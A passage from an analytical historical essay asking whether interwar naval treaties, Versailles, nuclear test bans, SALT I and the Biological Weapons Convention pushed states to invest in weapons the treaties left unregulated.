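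Japan's military spending fits this motive. It began building 30 submarines between 1922 and early 1927, and a larger share of its submarines than of America's exceeded 1,000 tons, the size suited to long Pacific patrols. In 1925 the British naval writer Hector Bywater accused Japan of forcing a naval race. Japan's navy called the charge "sensational" but confirmed that it had 14 submarines under construction, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925). In 1928 Japanese engineers started work on an oxygen-fuelled torpedo that far outranged foreign ones. In 1931, after a second naval treaty, the government funded an expansion of the naval air service to 14 air groups, partly to make up for what the admirals thought they had lost in the treaty. Neither treaty limited torpedoes or land-based aircraft.

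But Japan might have needed substitutes even without a treaty. During the Washington talks, senior officers in Tokyo advised their delegation that "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". If they were right, an open race would have left Japan with a ratio below 60 per cent and at least as much reason to invest in torpedoes.

This assumes that the Americans would have raced. Congress spent the 1920s refusing to fund ships that the treaty allowed, and without a treaty it might well have abandoned its half-built battleships. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of interwar agreements, suggests that the balance in the Pacific might then have favoured Japan much more. Japan would have had more battleships and less need to offset a shortage of them. The treaty therefore displaced a good deal of Japanese investment if Congress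 would have stayed frugal, but little or none if Congress would have finished its programme.

The second possibility seems less likely, given how fast Congress was cutting the budget before the conference met. According to Costlow, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also privately saw no chance of building his own battleship programme and wanted to scrap it when he got the opportunity. A poorer Japan with fewer battleships would also have looked for cheaper weapons, so the treaty explains even less of the shift.

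### Did the limits make the American navy more inventive?

John Kuehn, a historian of the General Board, argues in the U.S. Naval Institute interview *Agents of Innovation* that the treaty improved the American navy. He credits Article XIX in particular. American war plans required the fleet to cross the Pacific and retake the Philippines, but the article ruled out new fortified bases along the way. So the Board planned a fleet that could operate almost without bases on land.

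Kuehn examines three programmes in detail. The navy modernised its old battleships under a clause that allowed some reconstruction. It worked on mobile bases, including floating dry docks that could repair warships far from home. It also designed a cruiser with a flight deck but never built one. Kuehn adds that the Board's submarine work in these years led to the *Gato* class, which was highly successful against Japanese shipping.

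The documents support him. Soon after the conference, the Board wrote a formal statement of naval policy based explicitly on the treaty, which the navy distributed throughout the fleet. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the navy, recommended battleship modernisation, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and 8-inch cruisers. Dingman describes this as an attempt to compensate for the lost bases. Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, judges that the book proves "hands down" that freezing battleship construction left the navy stronger by 1941.

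That verdict is too generous if it means that the treaty caused the improvement. Congress would probably have refused to pay for fortresses in the western Pacific even if the treaty had allowed them. The navy would still have lacked bases there, and its planners would have had most of the same reasons to invent floating docks. Article XIX made a likely shortage of bases certain, which perhaps made it easier to plan around.

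Tight budgets are another explanation. Eberle's list went to President Coolidge, who told the navy to choose among the items and cut its requests. Dingman credits a combination of treaty and budget limits for the American navy's innovative spirit. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, describe the British, American and Japanese navies as coping with new technology, lower spending and arms treaties at once. These pressures arrived within a few years of each other, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed. The effects also varied between navies. In Dingman's account, the Washington treaty reinforced British admirals' conservatism by prolonging their superiority.

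The United States also let its navy fall below the treaty limits to save money, while Japan built up to them, according to Nofi's *Warships After Washington*, a review of a book on the five fleets. A limit above what a state intends to buy can't push investment elsewhere. This weakens the argument about carriers in particular, since the United States was far below its allowance for most of the period. It matters less for the argument about battleship modernisation, because navies that couldn't replace their battleships had an obvious reason to improve them.

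Disputes over the treaty's wording also delayed modernisation. In March 1923 Congress voted $6.5 million to alter the main guns of thirteen battleships so that they could fire at a higher angle and therefore farther. Britain protested that this was a kind of reconstruction the treaty prohibited. The navy disagreed but postponed the work, and in 1927 its battleship guns still had a maximum elevation of 15 degrees. However, the General Board insisted that converting ships from coal to oil was legal, and Congress paid to convert six.

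American shipyards lost more naval skills than they redirected, and there is little sign that they kept their workers by building other weapons. In December 1926 the General Board warned that so few warships were under construction that specialised shipwrights were moving to other industries. Its members wanted more orders, so they had reason to exaggerate, but the warning fits the collapse in new ships and resembles what Admiral Beatty had feared for Britain.

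### The London treaty extends the limits

In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study estimates that more than 70 per cent of the three powers' warships were now under control. Japan was allowed almost 70 per cent of the American tonnage in these classes overall, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, though that ratio would be higher until the United States finished building its own. The limits also covered new construction. Britain, for example, could lay down and complete no more than 91,000 tons of new cruisers before the end of 1936, according to a minister in Hansard (1934).

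France and Italy stayed out of the new limits on smaller ships, which allows a rare comparison between countries inside and outside a treaty. In November 1931, according to Hansard's *Naval Armaments*, France had 31 submarines under construction, Italy 29, Britain 7, Japan 5 and the United States 3. France had fought submarine limits since the Washington conference, and Italy was competing with France at sea, so the two would probably have bought more submarines than the others anyway. But Japan had been one of the world's most active submarine builders a few years earlier, so the large gap between it and the two outsiders suggests that the new limits held Japan back.

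Investment then moved into the smaller gaps that remained. The London treaty exempted most surface warships under 600 tons, and the same Hansard table lists two Japanese torpedo boats under construction and two more planned. Their designers tried to fit much of a destroyer's armament into a hull small enough to escape the limit. One of the boats, *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934. Japan had also designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below 10,000 tons, the size above which the Washington treaty counted carriers. The London treaty closed that gap while the ship was still under construction.

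Cruiser building followed its earlier pattern on a smaller scale. The treaty put separate limits on cruisers with 8-inch guns and those with guns of about 6 inches, but ships in the second group could still be large. Britain began building small cruisers in the second group, hoping other countries would do the same. They didn't, and Time's *The Commons* reports that the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament Britain would switch to larger cruisers because the United States and Japan kept building them. The larger ships still fell under a tonnage cap, so the switch cost less than an open-ended race would have.

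The limits failed for a different reason, Japanese opposition. Katō Kanji's faction had fought the London ratios in Tokyo, and a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted them and later died of his wounds. Treaty supporters gradually lost influence in the navy. By 1935 Japan was demanding equality with Britain and the United States, and its delegates left the next conference on 15 January 1936 when the other two refused. The treaty's broader coverage seems to have reduced the shift of investment into unregulated weapons, but it also gave Japanese opponents more to resent. The invasion of Manchuria and the rise of the army would have strained the system in any case, so it is uncertain how much the London treaty contributed to the failure.

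### Did Versailles push Germany into rocketry?

The Treaty of Versailles, imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It allowed 288 field guns, none larger than 105 millimetres in calibre. It didn't mention military rockets, which hardly anyone then took seriously. People often cite this omission as the reason the German army began funding rocket research in the early 1930s. That research eventually produced the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile.

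Some of the evidence for this comes from Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the rocket programme. He wrote after the war that the treaty had led his department to look for weapons it didn't forbid. His account is plausible, since the officers were artillery specialists and a rocket could do the job of a very large gun, but he was recalling events from decades earlier. Michael Neufeld's history of the programme, *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), gives more attention to Karl Becker, the ordnance officer who sponsored the work, to a German craze for rockets and space travel in the late 1920s, and to the hope for a surprise weapon that would stun an enemy.

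The timing fits Neufeld's emphasis better. The limits on artillery came into force in 1920, but the army took up rocketry about ten years later, soon after the craze. If the lack of guns had been the main motive, the army would probably have started earlier, although liquid-fuelled rockets were barely possible before then. Goddard launched the first one, in the United States, in 1926.

The German army was also breaking the treaty. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study finds that Germany systematically evaded some of its limits on troops and weapons. For instance, it trained pilots and tank crews at secret bases in the Soviet Union. An army prepared to do that didn't need a legal substitute for heavy guns, though engineers could at least test rockets near Berlin with little risk of a diplomatic scandal. The same study finds no evidence that the naval powers broke the Washington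 or London limits, which makes displacement more plausible in their case.

Versailles didn't limit the Soviet Union's artillery, yet the Soviet military was funding rocket research by the late 1920s, and the state set up a rocket institute in 1933. This shows that an army free to buy as many heavy guns as it could afford might still pay for rockets. But the Soviet work differed from Germany's, with much of it going into short-range solid-fuel rockets, so it can't establish that Germany would have built the V-2 without the treaty.

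Germany spent most of its rocket money after the limits had ended. The army hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932 and gave his group a small budget. After Hitler repudiated the military restrictions in March 1935, Germany openly built guns of whatever size it wanted, but spending on rockets still grew. The large research station at Peenemünde opened in 1937, and the V-2 made its first successful flight in October 1942. At most, Versailles helped a small research group get started. The later investment depended on Hitler's rearmament and on the officers who persuaded his government to pay for it.

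## Historical evidence from nuclear test bans and missile limits

The first treaty on nuclear testing required a much smaller change than the limits on battleships, which had made navies buy a different kind of ship. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their laboratories could still test the same warheads in underground shafts.

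In 1998, Robert Norris and William Arkin, researchers who tracked nuclear arsenals, published counts of all known nuclear tests. In the table, "open" tests are those in the three environments where the treaty banned testing.

| | US, open | US, underground | Soviet, open | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
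| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The best-known complaint about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is that both countries moved underground and tested faster than before, but only the United States tested faster. Herbert Scoville, who had worked at the CIA and the American arms control agency and wanted more arms control, made this complaint in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977). The United States held 268 tests in the ten years to 1962 and 389 in the ten years from 1964, while the Soviet total fell from 218 to 174. The earlier decade included a moratorium of almost three years, without which the American increase would look smaller and the Soviet fall larger.

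American underground testing peaked in 1962, the year before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States had held its first fully contained underground test in Nevada in 1957, and by 1962 most of its tests were underground. The treaty moved the rest, including the largest. It therefore seems to have displaced only a modest share of American testing, although engineers may have developed underground testing partly because they expected a ban, since formal talks had begun in 1958. The treaty displaced almost all Soviet testing. Soviet scientists had held two underground tests before the treaty, and they held 110 in the seven years from 1964. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, so better drilling can't fully explain why the other countries moved their tests underground.

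Moving the tests underground greatly reduced fallout. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. Some underground tests leaked, including one in Nevada in December 1970 that sent a radioactive cloud across several states. Underground tests were also smaller. Counting all countries, they outnumbered atmospheric tests by more than three to one but released about 90 megatons of explosive energy, compared with 440. Scoville thought the most anyone could say for the treaty was that it protected the environment. That is a fair description, and it means that the underground tests did much less harm than the atmospheric tests they replaced.

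### The price of ratification

Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to get the treaty through the Senate. They asked for four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and better ways to detect Soviet tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

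Scoville blames this kind of politics for the extent of underground testing, and he suspects that Soviet leaders faced similar pressure. But the two sides also disagreed about inspections. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Without the safeguards, the treaty would probably still have allowed underground tests, though the laboratories might have had less money to spend on them.

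Scoville suggested that the negotiators could at least have frozen underground testing at existing or low levels. A freeze at the existing level would have done little to limit American testing, because it would have allowed 57 tests a year, more than the United States ever conducted again.

The next limit affected the timing of tests. In July 1974 the two superpowers agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but the ban did not begin until 31 March 1976. According to Scoville, the United States held 15 tests above that size in the 20 months before the ban began, compared with three in the previous three years. Weapons developers also used the deadline to ask Congress for extra money. Japan had hurried to finish the *Mutsu* for much the same reason. A long delay between signing a limit and applying it gives countries time for this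 sort of rush.

### From test shafts to supercomputers

The United States stopped nuclear testing after an explosion in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that autumn, although no treaty required one, and President Clinton extended it. In 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries have to ratify it first, and the United States, China and India are among those that haven't. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

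Without test explosions, the weapons laboratories needed another way to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The Stockpile Stewardship Program, set up in 1993 and 1994, combines computer simulation with inspections of old warheads, giant lasers, X-ray machines and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. After the directors of the three laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, assured Clinton that the programme could replace testing, he made its funding one of his safeguards for a complete test ban in 1995. His administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year, when the Energy Department's whole budget for nuclear weapons work had fallen to about $3.2 billion.

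Computing was a large part of the plan. The Energy Department expected its new supercomputer programme to cost about $5 billion between 1996 and 2004. The programme's first machine, ASCI Red at Sandia, cost about $55 million and was the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second. In 2008, Roadrunner at Los Alamos was a thousand times faster. El Capitan, a $600 million machine at Livermore, ranked as the world's fastest computer in November 2024, at about 1.7 million trillion calculations a second.

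The Energy Department's weapons budget rose from $6.4 billion in 2010 to $19.1 billion in 2024, but most of the increase went on refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories. The computing programme received $700 million to $800 million a year in the early 2020s, which by 2023 was less than 5 per cent of the weapons budget.

The laboratories have recently started using commercial AI on and alongside these machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists at all three laboratories can use, and Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network later that year. Livermore gave about 10,000 staff access to Anthropic's Claude in July. In October Los Alamos announced Mission, a computer for classified simulation and AI work that it expects to start using in 2027. A month later President Trump ordered the Energy Department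 to build a shared AI platform from its scientific data and supercomputers, aiming for a first working version by August 2026.

There is strong evidence that the end of testing led to the supercomputer programme. Officials justified the programme as a replacement for testing, and it began within four years of the last test. France also paid for a simulation programme, with supercomputers and a giant laser, after ending its tests in January 1996. Some of the growth in computing would have come anyway, since weapons designers had always wanted the fastest computers. Los Alamos received the first Cray-1 supercomputer in 1976, a year in which the United States held 20 tests. But the end of the Cold War was reducing the demand for new warheads, and without the need to replace testing, the laboratories would have struggled to get billions of dollars for computers in the 1990s.

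The link to AI is much weaker. Commercial companies developed the models, mostly for civilian customers, and other large research organisations adopted them at about the same time, so the laboratories would probably be using them even if they were still testing. The end of testing did give the laboratories bigger computers, more people who know how to run them, and detailed simulations that could help train specialised models, which may have made AI somewhat more useful to weapons designers.

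This is not strictly a case of a treaty displacing investment, because American law and policy ended the tests. The expected Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty mattered mainly through the promises Clinton made to win support for it. The nuclear weapons laboratories kept the money even though he failed to get the treaty ratified.

The shift to simulation also made the treaty harder to complete. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, objected in 1996 that the text would let the nuclear powers keep refining their weapons in laboratories. The objection was easy to make because the United States was openly funding simulation as a substitute for testing. India refused to sign, and the treaty can't enter into force without India. But India also wanted to keep its own nuclear option open and tested weapons in 1998, so a stricter text might not have changed its decision.

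### The warheads that SALT I left free

The missile agreements of 1972 had a much larger gap. On 26 May President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences to two sites in each country, one protecting the capital and the other a field of intercontinental missiles. A five-year Interim Agreement stopped both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. SALT I did not cap warheads. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a history of the negotiations that followed, notes that it also put no limit on modernising existing weapons.

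The freeze did not stop the United States from building any launchers that it was about to build. It had 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles in 1969, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). Defence secretary Elliot Richardson gave Congress the same numbers for mid-1974 in his *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1974* (1973). But the number of warheads rose quickly. The following totals are approximate, come from the annual reports of American defence secretaries and include bombs carried by aircraft.

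| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

The United States added about 850 warheads a year in the two years before SALT I and about 930 a year in the three years after it. The agreement hardly changed the pace, as one would expect if the Pentagon was carrying out existing plans.

The Pentagon approved MIRVs for its main land-based and submarine missiles in the mid-1960s, first flew them in August 1968, and put the first ones into service in June 1970. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, had decided to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and MIRVs were a cheap way to hit more targets with the same number. The United States was using MIRVs as a substitute for extra launchers from the beginning, but under a limit it had set for itself.

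American leaders also made sure that the agreement wouldn't cover MIRVs. According to the Department of Defense's *Secretaries of Defense Historical Series* (2015), Nixon told his advisers in August 1971 that halting MIRV development would be even worse than stopping missile defence, and the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, called MIRVs the "one advantage we have" to offset the Soviet lead in missile numbers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing notes from the month of the signing, lists as a merit of the agreement that it interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting the American MIRV programme.

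MIRVs influenced the 1972 launcher freeze more than the freeze influenced MIRVs. The United States accepted a lower ceiling on launchers partly because it had already turned to MIRVs and had more warheads to put on its launchers. The sequence of a freeze in 1972 and more warheads in 1975 therefore doesn't show that the first caused the second.

Scoville, criticising the American MIRV programme, argues that MIRVs were meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so the need for them vanished once the ABM Treaty kept those defences small. The Pentagon then defended them as bargaining chips, weapons a state builds to trade away, but once it had deployed hundreds it could no longer persuade the Soviet Union to do without its own. On this view, the treaty should have reduced investment in MIRVs, which it did not limit, but failed to. However, in 1971 Packard and Nixon also wanted MIRVs to make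 up for the Soviet lead in launchers, and Packard thought they would help if China built more missiles. The ABM Treaty affected neither reason.

### Did the freeze push the Soviet Union towards bigger missiles?

The evidence for displacement is stronger on the Soviet side. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, dates the first Soviet MIRV test to August 1973 and the first deployment to early 1975. Over the next five years, the number of Soviet warheads more than doubled, while the number of launchers stayed under its ceiling.

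These missiles too were well advanced before the agreement could have influenced their design. In April 1973, less than a year after the signing, Richardson listed three new Soviet intercontinental missiles already in development and testing. A large missile takes much longer than that to design. The Soviet negotiators seem to have protected at least one of their new missiles through the agreement's wording. It banned the replacement of light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators refused to define either term. The United States announced its own non-binding definition. The new SS-19 had about 45 per cent more volume than the missile it replaced, well above the roughly 32 per cent that Washington thought the agreement allowed.

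Even so, the freeze may have led the Soviet Union to put several warheads on more of its missiles than it had planned. That depends on whether it wanted more launchers. Scoville says that it reached about 1,600 intercontinental missiles a year before it signed, and that this was apparently as many as it wanted. If so, the freeze didn't block any launchers it wanted to build, and there was no investment to redirect to warheads. The American briefing notes are based on the opposite assumption, that the Soviet Union would have kept building at the same rate without the freeze.

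The Soviet Union may have halted at 1,600 missiles because of the talks rather than because it had enough. In May 1971, a year before the signing, the two governments announced an understanding that the Soviet Union would stop work on new launchers while they negotiated. American intelligence had put the Soviet total at only 900 in 1968, and a programme growing that fast might not have stopped by itself.

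The Department of Defense's history of SALT II is less cautious, and concludes that the lack of limits on MIRVs and modernisation made arms racing worse. The danger it describes is that a missile with several warheads can destroy several missiles on the other side, so a country that strikes first uses few of its own missiles and may destroy many of its enemy's. The shift from single warheads to MIRVs on land-based missiles probably did more than any other shift in this period to make a surprise attack look worthwhile. But it would be more accurate to say that SALT I failed to prevent this shift than that it caused it.

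### A cruise missile to bargain with

The long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies to its target under power, is the best American example of a weapon that a treaty helped to create. The United States had largely given up on long-range nuclear cruise missiles in the late 1950s, when ballistic missiles proved better. In June 1972, within a month of the SALT I signing, the Pentagon proposed a new one that submarines could fire from their torpedo tubes.

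Huisken finds it odd that the United States took up the strategic cruise missile without the long debate over need and numbers that normally preceded new American strategic weapons. He traces the decision to the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, and judges that neither had a clear or convincing military case. Laird wanted to show the Soviet Union that the United States would match its build-up. Foster worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads, and thought a small, low-flying weapon would be useful insurance.

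Huisken also finds clear evidence that Laird and Foster's project was partly a bargaining chip. The Soviet navy already had cruise missiles, and early in SALT I Soviet negotiators apparently refused to discuss them. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union would have no reason to change its mind until the United States had something similar to trade. Scoville says more simply that Laird started the programme because the Interim Agreement didn't forbid it and the navy had nothing else to work on. Both accounts tie the missile to the negotiations, but Scoville's implies that a ban in 1972 would have been easy, while Huisken's implies that the Soviet Union had resisted one. In 1973 the Pentagon confirmed to a senator that the two sides had discussed cruise missiles of intercontinental range, but didn't say how far the discussions got.

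Technology also played a part. American designers had re-examined cruise missiles in 1971 and 1972 and found that they could now build a far better one. It would have about the same radar signature as a seagull, and it could check its position by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The Air Force already had a related project, an armed decoy for its bombers. Some kind of American cruise missile would very likely have appeared in the 1970s even without SALT I. The submarine version would probably have come later, and only after someone had identified a military use for it.

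The missile was a poor bargaining chip because the people who were supposed to trade it away came to want it. Kissinger, who had supported it as something to give up in the next round, said he was surprised that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with it. In a December 1974 review, the Pentagon considered cancelling the Air Force's separate cruise missile but kept both, mainly because the two had to fit different launchers and partly because officials thought two visible programmes would help them bargain. NATO allies in Europe became interested too. After President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, the air-launched version became a central part of American plans.

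By then the missile was obstructing the next treaty, as can happen in the models of narrow limits. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974, including a rule that long-range missiles on bombers would count towards the total. Soviet officials understood this to include cruise missiles. The Americans said it covered only ballistic ones, although they were not even planning an air-launched ballistic missile. Huisken sides with the Soviet reading and thinks resentment over the dispute was a major cause of delay. The two sides did not sign SALT II until 1979, and the Senate never ratified it.

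Cruise missiles were also harder to limit than the weapons SALT I had covered. An inspector can count missile silos in satellite images, but can't tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by looking at it. An attack submarine might carry two cruise missiles or more than twenty. But cruise missiles take hours to reach a distant target, so they were less suited to a surprise attack than MIRVs on land-based missiles. The shift to cruise missiles therefore made verification harder, but probably raised the risk of war less than the shift to MIRVs did.

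### Where the missile-defence money went

Scoville wrote that the funds saved on missile defence under the ABM Treaty "were frequently diverted toward offensive programs", because the military and its supporters wanted new weapons in return for accepting the treaty. He argued that the treaty should instead have reduced the demand for offensive missiles, since neither side now needed extra ones to get past the other's defences.

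The Joint Chiefs disliked the higher Soviet ceiling on submarine missiles, and the day before the signing they agreed to support SALT I only if the government sped up its offensive programmes. On 6 June 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he couldn't support the agreement if Congress refused to fund new offensive weapons. A few days later, Secretary of State William Rogers complained to Nixon that Laird had tied ratification to the B-1 bomber and Trident, a new missile submarine (State Department, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*). Nixon wanted both weapons, but he thought that Laird had been too threatening and that each request should stand on its own merits. The Senate nevertheless held hearings that summer on an *Amended military authorization request related to strategic arms limitation agreement* (1972).

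But the estimates suggest that the treaty diverted little money in the first year. According to the Department of Defense's history, Philip Odeen, a member of the National Security Council staff, estimated that cuts to Safeguard, the American missile-defence system, would save about $700 million in fiscal year 1973. New work that Laird proposed would cost about $168 million, leaving a net saving of about $540 million. Even if Laird had spent all the money for new work on offensive weapons because of the treaty, he would have diverted only about a quarter of the savings from Safeguard.

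The larger offensive programmes also began earlier. Packard approved the faster schedule for Trident in December 1971, five months before the signing, so Nixon can't have first sped it up in May to win over the Joint Chiefs, as Scoville had heard. They may have obtained a promise not to slow it down again. Laird had recommended the money in October 1971 as an answer to Soviet missile building, but the talks also influenced the decision. Pentagon officials thought a new submarine would put pressure on the Soviet Union to accept a freeze, although Laird publicly denied that Trident was a bargaining ploy. The B-1 was older still, and the Air Force had chosen a company to develop it in 1970.

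Later budgets include figures more favourable to Scoville, but they still make a large transfer from defence to offence unlikely. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that Nixon requested $1.3 billion for Trident, $500 million for the B-1 and $125 million for cruise missiles. The total is far more than Safeguard's savings in 1973, but only the cruise missiles, about 6 per cent of it, began after SALT I. The Pentagon's overall budget for strategic forces stayed at roughly $7 billion a year between 1972 and 1976, while inflation reduced its value by about a quarter. That category leaves out much of the research on new weapons, so it understates spending on Trident and the B-1.

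Total military spending is even less useful as evidence. Richardson reported that it had fallen from $113.4 billion in 1968 to an expected $79 billion in 1974, in constant prices, but the main reason was the withdrawal from Vietnam. Safeguard's $700 million was less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and moving all of it to submarines would not have visibly changed the total.

It's also doubtful that the treaty saved the $700 million. In the same conversation with Rogers, Nixon said that the agreements gave up nothing that Congress would have paid for. Safeguard had once survived in the Senate by a single vote, and he didn't think another site would get through. He said this in private, but he was repeating an argument he had just used on Republican leaders. A White House count in April 1971 supports him, with 51 senators ready to vote against that year's programme. The House was more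 supportive of Safeguard, and on 27 June 1972, a month after the signing, it voted 258 to 116 against cutting $350 million from it, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 475*. Without a treaty, Congress would probably have kept paying for a small system and refused the full one. If so, the treaty saved less than Odeen's figure suggests, and there was less money to divert.

In one respect, the ABM Treaty briefly increased demand for a weapon it limited. It allowed a missile defense site around Washington, which the Pentagon had requested during the talks without a careful plan to build it. Nixon had never much wanted the site, and Kissinger called the request a major mistake. Yet Nixon told congressional leaders that the country should now build it, because leaving the allowance unused would send the Soviet Union the wrong signal. Congress didn't fund it, and in 1974 the two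 governments reduced the limit to one site each.

### Did either side respond to the other at all?

Scoville expected a limit on defences to reduce the number of offensive missiles because he thought each superpower armed largely in response to the other. Many officials and historians reject this action-reaction account. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) collects much of their evidence and quotes Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". If he was right, the new Soviet missiles that arrived after 1972 are not evidence of displacement.

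Trachtenberg and colleagues were defending American nuclear modernisation against the charge that it starts arms races, and many of the people they interviewed had helped to run it. They grant that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other, and say that American inaction often prompted Soviet action. Acting because of American inaction is still a response to the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the view of one former official they quote, who said it was false that the Russians react to America at all.

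The 1981 official history by Ernest May and three colleagues finds "complex patterns of mutual influence". It concludes that no general rule about action and reaction, Soviet designs or the momentum of technology holds up when the sequence of events is examined closely. This fits SALT I fairly well. Soviet missile numbers influenced the American decision to keep MIRVs, and Soviet naval missiles gave Laird and Foster a reason to pursue the cruise missile, while Trident and the SS-19 were both under way before the treaty.

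A 1995 Pentagon study suggests a different cause of displacement. It concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built owed more to its defence industry, whose managers needed stable and continuous production. Factories run this way would have kept making missiles for existing silos after a treaty stopped the construction of new ones. If the study is right, SALT I may have affected what the Soviet Union built more than how much it spent.

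## Historical evidence from bans on chemical, biological and other weapons

SALT I let each superpower keep thousands of nuclear weapons outside its limits. A treaty that bans a whole class of weapon leaves a state fewer choices. The state can give up the weapon, replace it with something different that does the same job, stay outside the treaty, or join and cheat. Governments responded in all of these ways to the bans on biological weapons in 1972, chemical weapons in 1993, antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

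### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. President Nixon announced the end of the offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and the government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons were slow and unpredictable and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the armed forces had little to replace. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main research centre, became a cancer laboratory, and the Army kept another part for research on vaccines and other defences. There is no clear sign that the savings paid for a substitute weapon.

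Nixon's November 1969 announcement left open whether it covered toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff hoped to keep the option of making them. Nixon renounced toxin weapons as well in February 1970, within three months of the first announcement.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed on 10 April 1972, uses a general-purpose criterion. It bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, but it provides no way to check what a laboratory intends to use them for. Leitenberg notes that Britain's draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspection, and that the American and Soviet negotiators dropped both.

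At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production sites, spread across three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight of the sites were reserve factories that could have started large-scale production within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, ranks the programme as by far the largest biological weapons programme any country has run.

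This was cheating rather than displacement, because the Soviet Union put more money into the germ weapons that the convention banned. The research is a partial exception, because the convention didn't ban research, but its purpose was to produce banned weapons. The Soviet programme is therefore better evidence for Dodge's claim that states ignore treaties when it suits them than for the claim that treaties push investment into unregulated technologies.

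The convention might still have made the programme bigger. Once the United States had given up biological weapons, a secret Soviet arsenal would have no American counterpart, which could have made it more attractive. Leitenberg's account suggests that science and lobbying mattered more. The new programme set out to use molecular genetics, which was just becoming practical, to pursue aims that both countries had held before 1969. A small group of senior scientists, generals and defence-industry officials kept it going. The Central Committee made its decision before the convention was signed, but diplomats had already finished the text, so the decision could still have been a response to the treaty. The convention's effect on how the Soviet Union organised the work is clearer, because a legal programme would have had much less need for a civilian front.

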